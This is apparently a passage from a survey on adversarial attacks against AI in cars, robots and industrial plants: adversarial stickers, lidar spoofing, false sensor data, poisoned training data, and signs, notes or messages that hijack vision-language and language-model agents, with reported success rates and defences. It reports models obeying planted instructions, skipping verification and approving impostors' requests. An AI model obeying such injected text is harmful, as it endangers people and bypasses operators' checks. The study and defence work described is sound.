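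The team also used the formulas to rescore the older methods, this time with full access to the target network and at speeds of 25 to 35 mph. RP₂'s success rate was 56.8% when averaged over images but 6.6% when measured over the whole approach to the sign. The same change in measurement lowered FTE's rate from 47.5% to 5.2% and SIB's from 87.1% to 45.1%. A version of SIB that creates a false stop sign reached 87.6%. On networks the attacker had no access to, SIB hid a sign 12.4% of the time and produced a false one 64.2% of the time.

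Memory can't fully explain why attacks failed on the roof. The one car without memory resisted all six attacks on its stop sign, and the car that failed to show the stop sign in two combinations has memory. At least some of the stickers must have failed because a pattern made for one network didn't work on another.

### A stronger result with false signs

If the formulas are right, attackers should do better with false signs. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of attack on production cars from two leading brands. Two of them also worked on the four-car study. They used an image generator to make designs that look like logos or street art but that a neural network labels as traffic signs. A driver passed each design ten times on a sunny afternoon, with the design either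 ahead of the car or off to one side. In 97% of the passes, the car displayed a 5 km/h speed limit or a "Children Crossing" sign that didn't exist.

The jump from 6.67% to 97% has at least two causes. The goal changed from hiding signs to faking them, and the method improved. In a digital test on eight networks, the new designs averaged 82.7%, while two older ways of making false signs averaged 15.3% and 17.0%. The two studies also used different signs and possibly different cars, so their results can't show how much of the difference comes from memory.

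In a survey of 121 people, only 21% thought that pictures of the designs contained a real sign, compared with 90% for pictures of genuine signs. Tests that removed one feature at a time showed that this was because people depend mainly on the word, while the networks depend more on shape and colour. Without its text, a stop sign design convinced only 19% of people, but the network still recognised it as a stop sign 82% of the time. The network's rate fell to 69% when the red colour was removed and to 62% when the octagonal shape was removed.

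In both studies the researchers watched the display, so neither shows that a production car braked or sped up. Ma and colleagues tested the car's response in a simulator. The simulated car stopped for their false stop sign in all ten runs but never for the older designs, which it recognised too late to act on. The planner has time to respond to a design that the detector recognises from 30 m, but may not if the detector recognises it only from 15 m.

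Making a vision system mistake one sign for another is harder when the two look different. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025), which tested attacks using light people can't see, tried to cause five such mistakes and found it hardest to make a stop sign register as a speed limit sign.

### False and missing lidar returns

Many automated vehicles use lidar as well as cameras. A lidar sends out infrared laser pulses, times their echoes and builds a three-dimensional picture from the resulting points. An attacker with another laser can add false points that look like an object (injection) or disrupt the true echoes so that a real object vanishes from the picture (removal).

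Until recently, the target in lidar spoofing experiments stood still or moved at no more than 5 km/h, and the attacker was at most 15 m away. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) describes a device that finds and follows a lidar on an approaching vehicle from 110 m. Against a vehicle at 60 km/h, the device removed objects from the lidar's data at least 96% of the time until the vehicle was 20 m away, roughly its braking distance. It could also inject more than 1,000 false points at that speed.

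The stopping-distance formula gives about 28 m for a car travelling at 60 km/h with a delay of 0.5 s and a deceleration of 7 m/s². If an obstacle first appears on the car's lidar at 20 m, the car still hits it at about 39 km/h.

Sato and colleagues also attacked a vehicle driven by Autoware.ai, a widely used open-source driving system, and it hit a mock car that it had failed to detect. They ran this test at 5 km/h, at night on a private road, to avoid damage. They have shown removal at high speed, but not yet a collision at high speed.

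The device combines an infrared camera, a precise motor and an array of lasers, and the team assumed a straight, flat road and a lidar at a known height. *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of lidar attacks, describes two defences in newer lidars, random pulse timing and "pulse fingerprinting", by which a lidar recognises its own pulses. Random timing defeats attacks that must synchronise with the scan, but some removal attacks don't need to synchronise. Sato and colleagues used some knowledge of the scan timing to remove over 96% of the points in a 20°-wide window, even on a lidar with fingerprinting. A stronger fingerprint would need more laser pulses, and the extra power could harm people's eyes or shorten the lidar's range.

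False objects are harder to use than those figures suggest. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 121 papers on sensor attacks and warn that "component-level success does not guarantee system-level harm". To make a car brake hard, a false obstacle normally has to be close, and placing one within 5 m of a modern lidar remains difficult. But the review also notes that if a more distant false object appears to move, the car's software may predict that it is about to cross the car's path, and brake in response.

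A vehicle can also use lidar to work out where it is, by matching the points to a map. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) extended spoofing to this function. It reports that the best earlier attacks could overwrite 99% of the points within an angle of 83°. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) used ordinary mirrors instead of a laser. The mirrors reflect the lidar's own pulses and can make an object disappear or create one where there is none.

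### Text in the camera's view

Stickers and lasers make a machine perceive something wrongly. Some newer robots and driving systems use a vision-language model, which takes in both images and text, to decide what to do next. Such a model can read a sign correctly and then obey it, even though the sign came from a stranger. *The Shawshank Redemption of Embodied AI* (2025) says the model treats instructions written on a wall as legitimate commands. This attack does not use a small perturbation δ, and anyone who passes can read it.

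In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) call this command hijacking. They searched for sign wording and colours that would work across many views of a scene, then tested the signs on OpenAI's GPT-4o and InternVL 2.5, a smaller open model. They assume the attacker knows the robot's task and can send test images to the model beforehand, but has no access to its inner workings.

| What the sign was meant to cause | GPT-4o without a sign | GPT-4o with the sign | InternVL with the sign |
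|---|---|---|---|
| A drone picks a crowded roof for an emergency landing | 0% | 73% | 66% |
| A driving agent chooses a wrong manoeuvre | 6% | 82% | 55% |
| A drone picks out the wrong car to follow | 0% | 92% | 93% |
| A small robot car drives on, with the sign on the obstacle ahead | 4% | 88% | 54% |
| A small robot car drives on, with the sign beside its path | 4% | 93% | 42% |

The first three rows come from digitally edited images. For the last two, the team printed the signs and photographed them with the robot car's own camera, in varied positions and light. Even without a sign, InternVL wrongly output a command to drive on in 17% of cases, so its figures overstate the sign's effect.

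In its written reasoning, GPT-4o identified the vehicle ahead and noted that moving forward could cause a collision, but then took the words on the sign as evidence that going ahead was safe. A better camera or object detector would not have prevented the error, because the model had perceived everything correctly.

*Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper* (Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues, August 2026) reports a larger test of plain printed notes, without any search for effective colours. In each of 5,670 trials, a model saw one photograph and returned a plan for sorting fruit and vegetables into coloured baskets. The notes redirected GPT-4o in 27.0% of attack trials, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in 29.4% and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B in 5.0%. A harmless note ("Have a nice day!") never changed the result.

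Notes that looked like ordinary labels never worked, but notes written as if they came from an operator or a safety system redirected GPT-4o and Gemini in 57% to 80% of trials, depending on how the real operator had phrased the task. Both models were most vulnerable when the operator had stated the full sorting rule, perhaps because a note could then be read as a change to that rule. This conflicts with normal engineering practice, in which specifying a machine's task more precisely makes it safer.

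In 99.9% of the successful attacks, the model's reasoning referred to the note. Samarakoon and colleagues conclude that the models knowingly deferred to it, and that Qwen resisted mainly because it attended less to text. The evidence for their explanation of Qwen is mixed, because in about a fifth of the trials in which Qwen resisted, its reasoning mentioned the note and rejected it.

These experiments have limits. The fruit study used still images and no arm moved, and putting a banana in the wrong basket would not injure anyone. All the models came out in 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may respond differently. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of attacks on such robots, lists several attacks that researchers have tried only in simulation. It is also unclear how many robots in daily use let a model of this kind choose their movements without a further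 check.

### Adversarial training and input filters

The most direct defence is to train the network on attacks. In ordinary training, developers adjust the network's parameters θ to make its average error small. In adversarial training they make the worst error within a set of allowed changes small:

minimise over θ the average of max L(f(x + δ), y), where ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

L is the measure of error, y is the correct label, and the maximum is taken over all allowed changes δ. For every training image, the computer searches for a harmful change and then corrects the network for it. This is slow and often reduces accuracy slightly on normal images. It also protects mainly against the kind of change the developers anticipated. A network trained against faint noise may gain little protection against a bright sticker, and the formula does not cover mirrors or written commands.

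Filters clean up a network's input without changing the network. Ma and colleagues tested three programs that look for suspicious patches and remove them. Their false signs still succeeded 83% of the time with NAPGuard, 58% with SAC and 44% with NutNet. But with NutNet, the system recognised only 4% of genuine signs, which makes NutNet useless in a car. A fourth program, ContraNet, checks whether an image's meaning fits its label. It caught the false signs without text but missed those with text, even text that people couldn't read. They suggest making sign detectors depend more on text, since an attacker would then have to write "STOP" on the design and people would notice.

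For robots that read, text is the danger, so the defences point the other way. Samarakoon and colleagues tested three.

| Defence | Reduction in successful attacks | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the model to ignore text in the scene | 75% to 100% | GPT-4o still obeyed some notes every time |
| Ask the model in a separate query whether the plan fits the command | 85% to 100% | A second query for every plan |
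| Cover all text before the model sees the image | 100% | The robot can no longer read labels |

Covering the text stopped all 5,400 attacks. This defence would suit a robot that sorts fruit, but not one that fetches medicines by name or a car that has to obey road signs. The team hasn't yet tested these defences against signs optimised to defeat them.

### Comparing sensors and comparing moments

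A car with several sensors can check one against another, which engineers call sensor fusion. An attacker who creates a false object on the lidar must also contend with a camera that detects nothing there. Zhang and colleagues note that the attack works only if the false reading dominates when the software combines the two.

How much protection multiple sensors give depends on what the car does when they disagree. Suppose that a camera attack and a lidar attack each succeed with probability 0.3, independently of each other. If the car brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle, an attacker has to fool both to hide one, which works 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time. Faking an obstacle requires only one of the two attacks to succeed, which happens 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 51% of the time. If the car brakes only when both sensors report an obstacle, hiding one works 51% of the time and faking one works 9%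 of the time. Real systems combine sensor readings in subtler ways, but their designers still have to choose whether to accept more missed obstacles or more false ones.

Fusion also needs a second sensor that can perceive the same thing. Lidar can detect a flat board at the roadside but is of little use for reading what is printed on it. A map of known signs could help, but Wang and colleagues found no evidence of such a cross-check in the manuals and websites of 12 of the 13 car brands that they knew to offer sign recognition. *Seeing is Deceiving* points out that a mirror can produce a plausible lidar object with nothing to match it in the camera image. Defenders tend to assume that such mismatches are rare and therefore suspicious, but ordinary shop windows and polished lorries also reflect lidar pulses, so a car that treated every mismatch as an attack would raise many false alarms.

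Designers face the same choice with checks over time. Suppose they require three detections out of 20 before the car's sign memory stores a sign. The false sign with p = 0.1 now succeeds 32% of the time, down from 88% when one detection was enough. But the sticker with p = 0.9 hides a real sign 68% of the time, up from 12%. With these numbers, the two rates add up to 100% wherever the designers set the threshold. To lower both, they need a better detector or another source of information.

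Waiting for more images also delays braking. Tracking may even help an attacker, since the software fills in the images in which the attack failed and turns a flickering false object into a steady one. *ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark built on recordings from Waymo's cars, lets developers measure such effects for lidar. It tests how detectors that combine several scans handle false and missing points that begin and accumulate over time.

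### What a robustness certificate covers

None of these defences comes with a proof, and an attacker who knows about them may find a way round them. Certified robustness is an attempt to prevent this with a mathematical guarantee. The best-known method for large networks is randomized smoothing, in which the computer adds different random noise to many copies of an image and takes the label that the network gives most often.

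Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p_A a lower bound on the probability of the most frequent label, and p_B an upper bound on that of the runner-up. Then no change smaller than

R = σ/2 · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter the result. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. The idea is that a small change to the image moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so most of the cloud still falls where it fell before.

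With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, Φ⁻¹ gives 2.326 and −2.326, so R = 0.25 × 4.652 = 1.16. The guarantee covers faint changes to the whole picture, because an attacker who spreads a change of that size evenly over the 150,528 numbers of a small colour image moves each number by 0.003, less than one brightness step in an ordinary image file.

A visible patch changes the image by far more than the radius R. If each of the 300 numbers in a square of 10 × 10 pixels, about 0.2% of the picture, changes by 0.5, the size of the change is 0.5 × √300 = 8.7, more than seven times R. Even a single pixel that turns from black to white exceeds R, because three numbers change by 1 each, which gives √3 = 1.73. To cover the patch at the same probabilities, the noise would need a standard deviation of 3.7, almost four times the full range from black to white, and no network could recognise anything in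 such an image.

The guarantee also takes a lot of computation. To show with 99.9% confidence that p_A is at least 0.99, the network has to process 688 noisy copies of an image and give them all the same label. At ten images a second, that is nearly 7,000 runs of the network every second. Researchers have developed other certificates for patches, based on a limit on the area an attacker may cover rather than on the strength of the change. These fit stickers better, but the developer still has to know how large the sticker can be. Neither kind of certificate helps against a sign that the model reads correctly and then obeys.

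### Interference on real roads

The researchers in these studies worked in simulators, in laboratories, on private roads or in other places they controlled. People have used cruder methods against driverless cars in traffic. In San Francisco in the summer of 2023, protesters put traffic cones on the bonnets of Cruise and Waymo robotaxis, and the cars stayed where they were until somebody removed the cones. The protesters had noticed that the cars stopped for unexpected objects, and they used this cautious response to block the street without needing a surrogate model or a laser. Others have smashed or burned the cars.

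There appears to be no public record of a crash that investigators traced to an adversarial sticker, a spoofing laser or a planted text sign. This probably means that such attacks are rare, since anyone who wants to cause a crash has easier ways to do it. But some attacks could have gone undetected, because they leave no broken part and no trace of an intrusion. An infrared laser is invisible, and an attacker can take a sign down within minutes. Investigators could recognise the attack only if the car had saved its raw sensor data and someone compared it with the scene.

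## Manipulated data and instructions in factories and utilities

Most industrial AI receives numbers from sensors, records from databases, and text from staff, suppliers and other software, rather than camera images that a sticker or laser could alter. Koelemij points out that if this input is false, the AI can reason correctly and still make a decision that is unsafe for the real process. An attacker can falsify measurements while the plant runs, corrupt the data a model learns from, or plant instructions in text that a language model reads. Falsifying measurements usually requires a break-in at the plant or one of its suppliers, but an email may be enough to plant instructions.

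### A tank with a frozen level reading

Suppose an AI controls the inlet valve of a water tank to keep the level at 2.0 m. Outflow from the tank then drops, so the level rises by 0.1 m a minute, but an attacker holds the AI's reading at 2.0 m. The AI doesn't adjust the valve because its reading is on target. The tank overflows when the level reaches 4.0 m, after (4.0 − 2.0)/0.1 = 20 minutes.

A float switch at 3.6 m that works independently of the level sensor would trip after (3.6 − 2.0)/0.1 = 16 minutes, which leaves 4 minutes to act.

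| Minutes | Real level | AI's reading | With the switch | Without the switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 m | 2.0 m | No warning | No warning |
| 10 | 3.0 m | 2.0 m | No warning | No warning |
| 16 | 3.6 m | 2.0 m | The switch trips | No warning |
| 20 | 4.0 m | 2.0 m | Overflow, unless the inflow has stopped | Overflow |

Four minutes is enough for a motorised valve that closes in one minute, but not for an operator who needs five to reach a hand wheel. A switch at 3.2 m would give 8 minutes, but it would also trip more often when the level rises harmlessly. At any height, the switch helps only if its signal reaches the valve or the alarm without passing through equipment the attacker controls.

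Researchers have carried out a similar attack with real water at the Secure Water Treatment testbed (SWaT), which *SRLR* (2025) describes as a scaled-down treatment plant with six stages and 51 sensors and actuators. Its operators ran it normally for seven days and then attacked it for four. *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2025) counts 36 attacks, one of which falsified a level sensor's reading and switched off a pump to overflow a tank. SWaT's controllers followed fixed rules, so the attack did not depend on deceiving an AI. A learned controller is also vulnerable to false readings, and because it may combine many more of them in ways that are hard to inspect, engineers will find it harder to work out which false values are dangerous.

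### Why readings that agree can be false

Engineers do check whether readings make sense. In a tank with straight sides,

rate of level change = (inflow − outflow)/floor area

If the floor area is 10 m², the inflow 3 m³ a minute and the outflow 2 m³ a minute, the level must rise by 0.1 m a minute. A level reading that stays at 2.0 m is inconsistent with the readings from the two flow meters, and a simple program could raise an alarm long before the switch trips.

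But if the attacker also controls the outflow reading and sets it to 3 m³ a minute, the inflow and outflow readings match and the level reading is steady, as the equation requires. The program can compare the readings only with each other and with a model of the tank, not with the water itself. It will therefore accept these readings, along with any other false set that describes a possible state of the tank.

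A second level sensor on the same network adds little protection if one break-in lets an attacker alter both (a common-cause failure). A flow meter that belongs to the customer downstream would help more, because it would still show 2 m³ a minute. A sensor that signs its readings cryptographically would also help more, as long as the attacker can't tamper with the sensor itself. Staff can also check the level without the network by looking into the tank. CISA and its partners advise owners to train staff to check AI output against alternative sensors, including their own senses.

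Detection also depends on which physical relations are checked. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) tested such checks on recordings of 35 attacks on SWaT. A set of five relations covered links between actuators and the water balance of single tanks. It missed an attack that drained water through a filter-cleaning line for ten hours, because none of the five tracked water from one stage to another. A wider set of nine relations exposed 20 of the 35 attacks. Nobody had designed the attacks to satisfy these relations, so an attacker who knew them would probably evade detection more often.

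*Design and Detection of Covert Man-in-the-Middle Cyberattacks on Water Treatment Plants* (2025) simulates an attack on a fluoride dosing process by someone on the network between the controller and the plant. The attacker alters both the dosing commands and the readings sent back, so the controller receives the values it expects while people drink water with the wrong dose of fluoride. A detector that learned the signal's normal pattern performed better against this attack than a conventional one that adds up small deviations, particularly when sensors were noisy.

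### False solar data on a simulated grid

Power companies face the same problem when they rely on data from equipment they don't own. Solar installations report their output and voltage through their manufacturers' cloud services, so an attacker may be able to falsify the data without entering the utility's network. Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, cites 46 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2025 in the inverters and cloud platforms of three large manufacturers.

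Xia simulated a local grid with 26 solar installations. The operator had told groups of them to hold back power, and these groups asked to export more. An AI agent or any other program can make such a request. A safety check then uses a physical model of the grid to predict whether the voltage would stay within 5% of its nominal value, and tests whether the measurements are consistent with each other. Without an attack, the check rejected 99% of the unsafe requests used in the attack test. With false solar data, it approved 95% of them, although the largest change to any reported solar voltage was typically only about 0.5%.

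Such small changes were enough because the grid has few other sensors near each installation. When a solar unit's reported power changes by 100 kW, the estimate of the grid's condition changes too, typically leaving a mismatch of only about 1 kW for the consistency test to detect.

Xia then compared several ways to strengthen the check. All the safe requests were within 1% of the limit, so the figures in the last column are worse than they would be in daily use.

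| Check | Unsafe requests approved during the attack | Safe requests rejected without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Grid model with consistency tests | 95% | 3% |
| The same, with a 0.5% safety margin | 71% | 51% |
| The same, with a 1% safety margin | 22% | 100% |
| Ask the solar units for their readings again | 94% | 3% |
| Test whether customers' electricity meters agree with the estimate | 58% | 4% |
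| Recalculate the new voltage from those meters | 3% | 21% |

The last two rows use the same meters, up to four for each request, which the attacker can't alter. These independent measurements protected the grid only when they replaced the suspect ones in the calculation. Suppose the false estimate is 104.1% of nominal voltage, a meter reads 104.5%, and the model predicts a rise of 0.8 points. The estimate passes the consistency test because the gap of 0.4 points is close to a meter's ordinary error. Adding the predicted rise to the estimate gives 104.9%, just inside the limit. Adding it to the meter reading gives 105.3%, which is over the limit, so the check rejects the request.

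An attacker who knew about this defence could get around it too, by falsifying the solar units' reported output so that the model predicted too small a rise. The strengthened check then approved 87% of unsafe requests. Xia fixed this by calculating the rise from the operator's own commands. Attacks tailored to the repaired version still got 20% of unsafe requests through, so the 3% in the table applies only to an attacker who hasn't studied the defence.

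Errors in the utility's records led to unsafe approvals even without an attacker. When the records placed a solar unit on the wrong one of the grid's three phases, the ordinary check approved 42% of unsafe requests. The best defence, which adds a small trial step before the full change, still approved 12%. In this case, the meters were less independent than they seemed, because the utility used the same faulty records to decide which phase each meter was on.

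The simulated attacker knew the operator's model and measurements, which few real attackers would know. The voltage also never rose more than 6.5% above nominal, which may strain equipment or make inverters disconnect but is unlikely to injure anyone directly.

### Corrupted training data

A plant may use a learned anomaly detector to catch attacks that simple checks miss. Developers usually train it on recordings of normal operation, and it raises an alarm when new readings look different. An attacker who wants to corrupt the detector needs write access before training, either to the archive or to a workstation or program that prepares the data, but needs no access afterwards. The same damage can happen by accident, for instance if staff forget to label the hours of an earlier attack.

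The detector then learns that dangerous states are normal. If its training data contain many hours with the tank at 3.0 m, it may raise no alarm when the level drifts there. From 3.0 m, the tank takes 10 minutes to overflow instead of 20. The detector doesn't control the level, so an overflow still needs another cause, such as a stuck valve or a second attack. A corrupted model that sets the level could cause the drift directly. Koelemij warns of this kind of slow change, in which each step looks plausible but the steps together use up the plant's safety margin.

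Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, trained 11 detectors on SWaT recordings and added attack data to the "normal" data, in amounts from 1% to 10% of its size. They scored the detectors by F1, which combines the share of alarms that are justified with the share of attack data caught. A perfect detector scores 1, and one that sounds the alarm constantly would score about 0.22 on this data.

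| Detector | F1 with clean data | Attack data missed with clean data | Lowest F1 after corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder (a neural network for sequences) | 0.88 | 20% | 0.44 |
| Local outlier factor (compares local densities) | 0.88 | 14% | 0.22 |
| Nearest neighbours (compares distances) | 0.85 | 23% | 0.20 |
| Principal component analysis (finds overall patterns) | 0.81 | 31% | 0.77 |
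| Isolation forest (separates readings by random splits) | 0.73 | 42% | 0.73 |

The neural network had the best score with clean data, but its score fell by half with only 1% corruption. The two methods that compare each reading with its neighbours ended up no better than a detector that always raises an alarm. Isolation forest's score did not fall, but it missed 42% of the attack data even with clean data, so an owner who chose it for its robustness would have to accept that miss rate in everyday use.

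The experiment probably overstates the danger for the neighbour-based methods. Ozbek and colleagues divided the recordings at random, which can put one moment of an attack in the training data and the next in the test data. A detector that has learned the first as normal will accept the second. A new attack on a real plant would resemble the corrupted data less closely. The experiment may also understate the danger in other ways. The researchers did not optimise the inserted samples against any detector, and they set the alarm thresholds with clean, correctly labelled data, which a plant whose whole archive is corrupt would not have.

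Random noise in the stored readings did little harm, although the test covered only one noise level. A plant therefore gains more from checking where its training data came from than from cleaning up noisy values. CISA and its partners tell owners to keep control of their training data and restrict who can change it. They also recommend pushing data out of the plant network to the AI, so that the AI has no permanent connection into that network.

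### Hostile text in documents, messages and workplaces

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) explains that many language model applications put the developer's instructions and outside material into the same stream of text, with no reliable boundary between them. An attacker can therefore try to manipulate the model by writing an instruction into the outside material, a technique called prompt injection. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), the attacker only needs to place the text somewhere the model will read it, such as an email, a document or a database record.

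Technical documentation is one such place in industry. Companies use language models to turn existing documents into new ones, and *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) warns that hostile text can suppress or falsify information in the process. If a model copies a false pressure rating from a supplier's data sheet into a maintenance procedure, a technician may later install a part that bursts. The paper found no earlier research on injection attacks against industrial documents like these, so nobody knows how often they would work.

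*When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) considers instructions that reach a robot with its task, for example through a compromised task queue, or on a notice in its surroundings. A robot that obeys could carry a load into an area where people work. The researchers gave the models the notices directly as text, without a camera, so they call their success rates an upper bound. The fruit-sorting tests by Samarakoon and colleagues, which used photographs, suggest that such notices can also work through a camera.

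Xia tested hostile text on the simulated grid. Three Claude models from Anthropic handled export requests with tools for estimating voltages and reading independent meters, while an attacker falsified the solar data. Without the hostile text, the models nearly always read the meters, and none approved an unsafe request in full. Xia then told them, in a note supposedly from the company that manages the solar units, that verification wasn't required. Of 29 unsafe requests, Haiku 5.5 approved two without reading any meter, Sonnet 5.5 approved one after reading twelve meters in the wrong places, and Opus 5.5 approved none. These numbers are too small to rank the models, but they show that one sentence can sometimes stop a model from taking a precaution it had previously taken unprompted. An automatic check outside the models blocked all three approvals.

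A longer campaign of messages did more damage in *NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026), which put five language-model agents in charge of a simulated nuclear power plant, with roles such as reactor operator and safety adviser. Attackers could send up to ten messages, either posing as a regulator, manager or supplier or speaking through a compromised assistant program. An attack succeeded if the plant lost one of six critical safety functions, a category that in nuclear practice includes cooling the core. The simulator determined this from the state of the plant, so no one had to judge whether a reply sounded dangerous.

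When Lee and colleagues replayed 149 recorded attacks against four models, between 8.7% and 12.1% succeeded. New attacks written for each model succeeded more often, in 23.7% of sessions against GPT-5.4 mini and 37.5% against Claude Haiku 4.5, compared with 11.4% and 8.7% in the replay. Claude Haiku 4.5 therefore went from the less vulnerable of the two to the more vulnerable. The two sets of sessions differ in other ways, but a plant owner who tested models only with old attacks could easily choose the wrong one.

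None of the 149 attacks defeated all four models, but 50 defeated at least one. Lee and colleagues infer that the models have different weaknesses and that a panel of them, each with a veto, might offer good protection. The data don't establish this, because if each model had failed at random at its own rate, about 55 attacks would have defeated at least one and almost certainly none would have defeated all four. Each model faced each attack only once, so it is unclear whether the same attacks would succeed again.

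They also report that an AI safety adviser can help one model and harm another. With all other protections on and the plant starting in a steady state, adding the adviser cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.4 mini from 20.8% to 1.4%. For Claude Haiku 4.5 the rate rose from 33.3% to 43.1%, but with 72 sessions in each group, chance could easily produce a rise of that size. In the logs, the Claude-based adviser approved many requests from impostors that the GPT-based one had vetoed, which is better evidence that an adviser adds little protection when its underlying model believes impostors.

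### Experiments and real incidents

None of these experiments took place in a live plant, and in none of them did a deceived AI move real equipment.

| Work | Setting | What the attack deceived |
|---|---|---|
| Xia | Simulated grid | A physics-based check and language models |
| Lee and colleagues | Simplified, text-based plant simulator | Language models |
| *Design and Detection of Covert Man-in-the-Middle Cyberattacks on Water Treatment Plants* | Simulated fluoride dosing | A controller and anomaly detectors |
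| Ozbek and colleagues | Recordings from the SWaT testbed | Learned anomaly detectors |
| The original SWaT attacks | Testbed with real water and pumps | Conventional controllers |

No publicly documented industrial incident appears to have involved an adversarial input to an AI model. This may be partly because few plants let AI control anything. As on the roads, some attacks may also have gone unrecognised.

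Ordinary intrusions, by contrast, have caused physical effects for years. In Ukraine in December 2015, intruders took over the computers of electricity distributors and opened circuit breakers, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. There was no AI to deceive, and the intruders did not need one because they could send the commands themselves. *Large Language Models as Explainable Cyberattack Detectors for Energy Industrial Control Systems* (2026) assumes an attacker of this kind, who can insert or change messages on the control network. The TRITON malware, found in 2017, targeted a plant's safety controllers.

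The closest precedent for the frozen tank reading is Stuxnet, the malware that damaged uranium centrifuges in Iran and became public in 2010. It played back recordings of normal operation to hide the attack from operators and conventional software, but the malware itself gave the harmful commands.

Deceiving an AI therefore gives little extra power to an attacker who already controls the plant's network, though it can help hide the attack better. An outsider who can only send a supplier notice or falsify a solar panel's data gains much more, if the AI that receives the notice or data has permission to change a setpoint.

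## How people can stop or overrule the AI

An attacker who deceives an AI gains much less if a person has to approve each change the AI proposes, or can stop the machine in time. The forms of human override differ in who acts, what prompts that person, what the machine does next and whose command takes priority in a conflict. A driver can normally overrule the car by turning the wheel, but a person who advises a driverless taxi from an office usually can't overrule it, because the car may reject the advice.

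### Approval before action

The AI has the least authority where it can only make proposals. In a plant, a model recommends a new setpoint, and the operator's screen shows it next to the current one. If the operator accepts, the control system changes the setpoint and the ordinary controllers move the valves. If the operator rejects the recommendation or does nothing, the old setpoint stays. In some designs, the change instead goes ahead after a countdown unless the operator objects, so an operator who is busy with an alarm elsewhere approves recommendations without reading them.

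A recommendation can also go out of date before the operator accepts it. Suppose a tank overflows when its water level passes 4.0 m. The level is 2.0 m when a model recommends adding 10 m³ of water, which would raise it by 1 m. By the time the operator accepts 15 minutes later, another pump has raised the level to 3.2 m, so the added water makes the tank overflow. To prevent this, engineers can give each recommendation an expiry time and have the control system check it against current readings when the operator accepts.

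Some driverless vehicles also ask a person for approval. Aurora (2026), which develops driverless trucks, and six other companies described their practice in letters to US Senator Edward Markey. When a vehicle from Motional, a robotaxi company, meets unusual traffic controls at a pick-up point, it stops and sends a remote agent a proposed plan. The agent can approve the plan or suggest another path. The vehicle then checks its surroundings again and moves only if the software also finds the path clear. But the agent sees the scene through the vehicle's own cameras and sensors, so a misleading view could deceive both the agent and the software. At May Mobility, agents approve manoeuvres that fall outside the vehicle's pre-approved behaviour, and the system blocks expired commands.

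Human approval suits only decisions that can wait. It would not suit the response to the cooling failure described earlier, because the vessel's pressure becomes dangerous after 40 s.

### Takeover by a driver

A driver takes over by turning the steering wheel, braking or pressing a button. In a typical design, a sensor measures how hard the driver turns the wheel, and the automated steering switches off when that force passes a set threshold. If the threshold is too low, a knock from the driver's knee can switch it off in a bend. If the threshold is too high, a driver who swerves to avoid a child has to overpower the steering motor first.

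When a driver has to act depends on the kind of automation. In driver assistance (level 2 on the scale of the engineering association SAE International), the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road constantly and correct errors without waiting for a warning. The car may not give one, because software that misses a stop sign cannot warn the driver about it.

In conditional automation (level 3), the driver may attend to something else but must respond when the system issues a takeover request. It does this, using signals such as sounds and lights, when it detects a fault or is about to leave the conditions it was built for. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, normally gives the driver at least 10 seconds to respond before the car starts to stop itself. At 30 m/s (108 km/h), the car covers 300 m in that time, and the system must handle anything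 that happens on the way. A takeover request is therefore useful for hazards that can be detected well ahead, such as roadworks, but too slow for a pedestrian who steps out one second in front of the car.

If the driver doesn't respond, the car tries to reach a minimal risk condition. California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the text of the state's 2026 rules for autonomous vehicles, defines this as "a stable, stopped condition". The rules also require a test driver to monitor the vehicle and be able to take over immediately, even if the company designed the software to drive without anyone on board. Whether a person must supervise depends on the stage of testing as well as on the technology.

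When the driver and the automation give conflicting commands, the car normally follows the driver. Automated emergency braking is an exception, although many cars release the brakes if the driver presses the accelerator hard. Designers also have to decide how much of the automation should turn off when the driver takes over. In some cars, turning the wheel cancels the steering assistance but leaves the speed control on, so a driver who has just swerved must still brake.

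### Emergency stops and the three stop categories

A person can use an emergency stop without knowing what the AI is doing or why. Anyone within reach who sees danger can press the button, which overrides all other commands in every operating mode. The machine can restart only after someone releases the button and then gives a separate start command.

IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three categories of stop by what happens to the actuators' power. The table is based on Universal Robots' *Glossary*, which describes how a robot arm moves during a stop, and on the list of uses the company gives for its arms.

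| Stop category | How the arm stops | Power to the motors | Use on these arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Each joint brakes as fast as possible, and the arm may leave its programmed path | Off immediately | The arm exceeds a safety limit, or the controller detects a fault |
| 1 | The arm slows down along its path | Off once the arm has stopped | Emergency stop |
| 2 | The arm slows down and holds its position | Stays on | Protective stop, for example when a person comes too close |

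A category 0 stop cuts power immediately, but the machine may keep moving. A heavy saw blade without a brake may turn for a long time, and Schneider Electric's *Definitions* warns people to stay out of the area while a machine coasts to a halt.

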